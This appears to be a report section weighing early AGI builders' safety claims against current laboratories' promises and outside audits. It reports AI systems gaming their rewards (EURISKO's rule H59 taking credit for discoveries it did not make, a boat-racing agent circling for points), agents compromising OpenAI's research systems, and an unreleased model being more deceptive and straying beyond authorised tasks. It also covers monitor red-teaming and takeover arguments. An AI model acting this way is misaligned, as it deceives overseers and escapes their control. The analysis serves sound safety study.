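Outside testing has improved most. Nobody could find a benchmark score published by Cycorp, while people all over the world can try a new Claude or GPT model within hours of its release. METR has criticised Anthropic's own analysis more than once, despite the access it was given. Work inside the companies is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters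 most for the open forecasts, although this is still much better than having to trust Lenat's.

Some companies have moved their dates. Hassabis's drug trials slipped by a year, and Musk's products are often late too. OpenAI, however, has kept its March 2028 goal since announcing it, and Legg has kept his date for much longer. There hasn't been time for a real test, because Lenat also kept to his schedule for the first few years. If early 2027 passes without a system that fits Anthropic's description of "powerful AI", the company could admit the miss, as Goertzel did in 2001, or reinterpret the term to mean something slightly easier.

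The old condition, "if we get the funding", has nearly disappeared because the laboratories now have the money, but a new one may be replacing it. In July 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research systems, and it has promised to slow down or stop again if it can't make a system safe enough. This is a good policy, but it adds an unstated condition to every forecast. If March 2028 arrives without an automated researcher, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had paused for safety, and outsiders would need to know how long it had paused to judge whether the forecast had failed.

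## Safety claims, then and now

Some AI laboratories say that a system is or will be safe, and others say that they will solve a safety problem by a given date. Builders before deep learning made few such claims and hardly any with dates, so there are far fewer safety claims to check than timeline predictions.

Most of the founders did not address safety. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He gave no method for making it docile. In his 1972 questionnaire, Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of the respondents called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Hardly any of the respondents seem to have researched it.

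### A design for a friendly machine

The Singularity Institute made the first detailed attempt at a solution. Its planned seed AI was supposed to improve itself far beyond human ability, so the institute needed some reason to expect a good result. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes one in about 280 pages. Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly" if its actions benefit people and don't harm them, regardless of what goes on inside it.

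He ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it would stop working once the AI became much cleverer. He also thought it prudent to assume that people could not contain such an AI by force. That left the AI's own goals, and he proposed several ways to make them reliable:

- *Treat instructions as evidence.* Suppose a programmer tells a hospital AI to keep patients at 73°C and meant 37°C. An AI that takes the number as its final goal will kill the patients. A Friendly AI would treat the number as a clue to what the programmer wanted, and would suspect a typing error.
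- *Look at where a goal came from.* The AI would ask why its programmers had given it a goal, so that it could correct mistakes in its own design that they had not noticed.
- *Keep some absolute rules.* The AI would refuse to kill people even if its reasoning recommended it, because a mistake in the reasoning would be more likely than a genuine exception.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. He imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, so a Friendly AI would find out which side is safer and direct the cars there. Few political disputes are like this, and Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't think of an interesting real one that people had argued entirely over facts.

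Yudkowsky was hopeful about the ultimate result. Sceptics told a story about an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole Solar System into computers to solve it. Yudkowsky answered that the story works only because everyone who hears it can see that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. He wrote that if an AI fully understood how people make that judgement, its design might not need compromises.

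This argument needs a second step, because a machine can understand a judgement without acting on it. Today's chatbots can explain well why the AI in the story behaves badly, yet OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research systems. Yudkowsky meant his goal system to supply that step, but nobody built it.

Goertzel, then at Webmind, praised the work as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, thought it had neglected politics. Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable" and relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be best able to handle the problem. He may have been right about where the researchers would go. But Brinsa mentions that Dario Amodei, who runs one of the most advanced projects, called on the industry in September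 2026 to slow down. Amodei evidently doesn't think talented researchers are enough.

The design also kept changing. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) redefined Friendliness. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and would act where those wishes agreed. He joked that the text would go out of date in late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, then added that it had taken two days. Revising his ideas in public was honest, but it meant no one ever had a fixed proposal to test.

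### Raising OpenCog like a child

Goertzel's safety plan was closer to a working program. OpenCog's designers intended to give the system a few top-level goals and let it derive its own subgoals. For example, if a top-level goal is to help people, a subgoal might be to find out why a child is crying. The system could then pursue a subgoal at the expense of the goal it was meant to serve. The designers hoped to limit this risk by arranging the goals in a stable hierarchy and having people teach the system how to behave as it developed.

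The teaching mattered because Goertzel thought nobody could write human values down. People learn how to comfort a friend mostly by doing it or by being comforted themselves. He expected an AI to learn such things best by dealing with people, though he accepted that this came with no guarantee.

By 2010 some of the Singularity Institute's supporters were telling him that building OpenCog without a proof of its safety was equivalent to killing everyone. He replied in October, in an essay that also appeared on the site of the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies). He called their view the "Scary Idea": advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably wipe out humanity. He agreed that this could happen, but said that he had never seen a clear argument that it was likely. He therefore constructed one himself from four premises and said what he thought of each:

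1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. He found this reasonably plausible.
2. Human values are so complex and fragile that an AI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them. He doubted it, since values have always changed and already take many forms.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level will fairly probably improve itself too suddenly for anyone to stop it. He thought this very unlikely until a system had obviously matched a highly intelligent person.
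4. If that happens to an AI without a provably friendly design, the result will very probably be bad. He had no strong sense of the odds.

Goertzel also doubted that a proof was possible. A proof about an ideal computer applies to a real one only if our physics is right, and physicists revise their theories. Nobody knew how to state "friendliness" precisely enough to prove anything about it. He had sketched one design that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any practical AGI would be partly unpredictable.

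He proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers and household robots, studying their ethics and intelligence, and developing a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to prevent disasters.

His case against relying on proof has held up well. No laboratory has proved that its models are safe, and all the leading ones study existing systems to learn how to control later ones. The last step of his plan, the pause, is much weaker. He wrote in the same essay that humanity was not going to stop technological progress voluntarily, so it's hard to see how it would choose to pause.

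The two sides agreed on more than this exchange suggests. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of points they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course. (Muehlhauser, whose later work on old forecasts this report uses, ran the Singularity Institute at the time.) But Goertzel did not change his mind about the main point. In *Superintelligence*, a response to Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) still complained that people treated arguments that disaster was possible as if they showed it was likely.

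Lenat seems to have left no comparable plan for keeping a general intelligence under control. He came closest in a 2023 paper with Marcus, where they argued that people could trust a system more if it could show every step of its reasoning, as Cyc could. Showing the steps would help someone who had time to check them, but it would not ensure that the system had good goals. Voss does not seem to be known for a detailed safety design either.

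### Nobody tested these claims

Unlike the timelines, the safety claims were conditional. Yudkowsky and Goertzel described what would happen if somebody built a very capable machine to a certain design. The seed AI never existed, and OpenCog never came near a human level, so neither claim can be scored as right or wrong. The same is true of the institute's warning that an AGI built without a proof would probably kill everyone.

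Counting the absence of accidents as a success would be just as wrong. As far as anyone knows, Cyc ran for forty years without hurting anybody, but a program that needs a person to check each new fact has little opportunity to cause harm.

### The rule that took the credit

One program of that era, EURISKO, did produce useful evidence about safety. It won Lenat a war-game tournament by inventing new rules for itself. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 article about the program, describes a rule called H59 that rose almost to the top of the program's ratings without discovering anything.

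EURISKO kept a record for each concept and rule. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, The Computer With A Mind Of Its Own*, one slot gave the concept or rule's worth, up to 1,000, and another named its creator. At first every creator slot contained Lenat's name, but as the program ran, more and more contained the names of rules. EURISKO could therefore credit a rule for what that rule had helped to find.

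H59 soon had a worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but he couldn't see what the rule was doing that was so good, so he monitored it. The trick was simple:

1. Another rule proposed a conjecture, and EURISKO gave the conjecture a high worth.
2. H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.
3. EURISKO gave H59 a share of the credit, so H59's rating went up.

EURISKO generated H59 itself, without any intent to deceive. It kept the rules that had high ratings, but those ratings were a good guide to usefulness only as long as no rule could get credit for work it had not done. H59 could get such credit, so it received higher ratings than rules that made real discoveries.

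Lenat found this kind of problem "particularly difficult to prevent". EURISKO's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard he might add. In the end he put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not modify it.

The same process had won him the tournament. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people on board to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people, so the ship could fight on unimpaired. Lenat was pleased with such loopholes because he wanted to win, and he thought EURISKO found them partly because it had no common sense about how fleets ought to look. But H59 was a loophole in his own scoring system, and he had to close it.

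H59 is evidence about safety because it shows that a program can score well on its builder's measure without doing what the builder wants, and that this takes very little intelligence. It happened in a running program, even though Lenat was checking the program's work every morning. *Creating Friendly AI* could only discuss such failures in theory. Lenat's solution was sensible. He held that the part of a system that judges the rest should be kept where the rest can't modify it.

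The evidence for this bug is a single anecdote from the person who built the program, and the damage was trivial. We can't infer from it how often such bugs occur or how bad they would be in a more capable system. But similar behavior has since appeared in a system built with quite different methods. In 2016 OpenAI trained a neural network to play a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race. Researchers now call this reward hacking. There is more evidence for this one bug than for any of the early builders' safety designs.

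### Four years to solve alignment

Today's laboratories have made some safety promises with deadlines. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would try to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. A new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use it to do much of the remaining work. OpenAI said that success was not guaranteed, but promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

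OpenAI wrote in its announcement that solving the problem included convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that it had done so. The test is imprecise, but it at least leaves the verdict to outsiders, which almost none of the old forecasts did.

In December 2023 the team published an experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, because people may one day have to supervise machines cleverer than they are. A small model, about as capable as GPT-2, labelled training examples for the much larger GPT-4 and made many mistakes. The team trained GPT-4 on those labels with a method that gave weight to GPT-4's own confident answers. GPT-4 ended up close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, so it had not simply copied the small model's errors. The approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires.

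Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to the promised 20%. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams and continued working on alignment.

The forecast is still open because its deadline is July 2027. But by OpenAI's own test it had not been met by December 2026, and the new research timetable makes it look very unlikely to be met in time. The 2023 plan needed something like an automated researcher early enough to solve the problem by July 2027, and OpenAI now hopes to have one by March 2028.

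### Reading a model's mind by 2027

Anthropic's best-known safety goal with a deadline comes from Amodei's April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. By 2027, he wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from the activity inside it.

Amodei also made a slower forecast in the same essay. He compared his long-term aim to a brain scan for AI and said he would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because a tool could catch most problems before it was as good as a full scan. But 2027 was the company's goal, while he would bet on the later dates, so it would be unfair to score 2027 as his best guess.

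He described an experiment that suggests a way to test the goal. One group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw, and other groups had to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Anyone could repeat this with a hundred flaws and count how many the tools find.

Even a score of 90 out of 100 would not show whether the goal had been met. "Most model problems" includes unplanted problems that nobody has noticed, and no one knows how many there are. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident in training. The date for the goal has not passed, and when it does, it may still be impossible to tell whether the goal was met.

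### Written policies

Several laboratories have written down what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These promises concern the laboratories' own conduct, so they should be much easier to keep than a promise to solve a scientific problem, but the laboratories' record of keeping them is mixed.

Anthropic kept an important safety commitment in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could seriously help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, so it released the model with those safeguards as a precaution.

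In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic also promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not keep them safe enough. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise in a rewritten policy. Its executives argued that stopping alone while competitors carried on would not make the world safer. That may well be true, but the same argument applied in 2023, when people gave Anthropic credit for the promise.

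OpenAI changed its policy in a similar direction in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would announce any such adjustment publicly. Musk's xAI published a draft policy in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took a little over six.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz expects laboratories to modify a threshold once they have crossed it and nothing bad has happened. ICOT did much the same when it dropped translation from its headline goals. Moving a threshold makes sense if it turns out to be in the wrong place, but readers can tell whether that is the reason only if the company explained beforehand why it had put the threshold there.

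| Promise | Deadline | By December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: solve the core of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | Team dissolved after ten months, problem unsolved | Open, very unlikely |
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of its secured computing power for this | July 2027 | Team reportedly never got it | Not kept |
| Anthropic, 2023: stronger safeguards for models that might help make weapons | When needed | Applied in May 2025 | Kept, apart from a gap described below |
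| Anthropic, 2023: stop training if it can't keep models safe enough | None | Removed in February 2026 | Dropped |
| xAI, February 2025: final safety policy | May 2025 | August 2025 | Late, ratio 2.1 |
| Amodei, April 2025: interpretability detects most problems | 2027 | No agreed measure | Open |

### When outsiders check

Anthropic has also published a series of reports on how dangerous its models are. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, was voluntary, and the company described it as practice for obligations it might have later. Anthropic rated the risk that its summer 2025 models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible".

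METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on an unredacted draft of the report and agreed with its overall assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the later model Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

METR was much more critical of another report, from February 2026, on the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, although earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers this way. It also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI could do all of it. This second criticism held up. By the autumn, METR estimated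 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with people still directing the work.

The next report, in August, publicly put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, but Anthropic was less sure in private. METR thought an estimate of roughly two would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

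The difference between slightly under two and roughly two is small, and the company's overall conclusion still held. The case matters because the error made the company's position look more comfortable and readers of the public version could not have found it.

These checks also depend on the company's permission. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they worked only from the company's own report, so they could judge whether its reasoning was sound but not whether its facts were complete. METR saw far more internal data for the assessment of research speed, but it did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

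Outside testers from METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, which METR reported in October 2026 in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

Evidence on the other side includes OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

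OpenAI's decision to give up a major product weeks before its release is better evidence of care than any written policy, because a laboratory that only wanted to look careful would be unlikely to do that. The episode also shows that in late 2026, more than three years into its four-year plan, OpenAI could still train a model that behaved worse than the company wanted.

### Why a quiet year proves so little

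People can check a timeline forecast when its date arrives by seeing whether the system exists. A safety claim predicts that something will not happen, so one serious accident can refute it, but no period without accidents can fully confirm it.

Confidence in a model's safety should grow slowly as it passes tests. Suppose a model fails dangerously in a share *p* of its tasks, and the tasks are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3 ÷ *n*. So after 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that does a million tasks a day would fail dangerously about 300 times a day.

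The sum also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and they often don't. How much we can learn from a quiet period depends mainly on how likely a failure was to come to light. If you start out thinking that a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, a year without an incident should raise your confidence more if a failure would probably have been noticed.

| Chance that an unsafe system would have shown it within the year | Chance that the system is safe, after a quiet year |
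|---|---|
| 10% (hardly anyone looked) | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% (thorough testing) | 91% |

A year without incidents is almost no evidence of safety for the systems in the first row. Most of the early AGI projects belong in that row because their programs could do so little.

Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters that look for dangerous requests, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed in its August report that this protection had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised its estimate of the past risk as a result. The lack of any known disaster during those months was at least partly due to luck, or to nobody having tried, but an outsider could have cited it, along with the safeguards, as evidence that the policy was working.

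EURISKO also had a lucky escape when it produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. This rule happened to be one of the first it deleted, and Lenat wrote that the problem "solved itself". A record of only the damage done would have been empty, so it would not have included this incident.

Better tests would help, but models are becoming too capable for them to measure. The August report kept the risk from automated research at "low", with less confidence than before, partly because the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests. A test that every new model passes can no longer show how far a model's abilities go. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The August report raised the risk of harm from a model's own misaligned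 behaviour from "very low" to "low". The true risk is unknown, so nobody can check which of these two ratings was right.

Precautions make safety claims even harder to score. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can't show that the model would have harmed anyone. The public record would look the same whether withholding the model prevented a disaster or the model was harmless.
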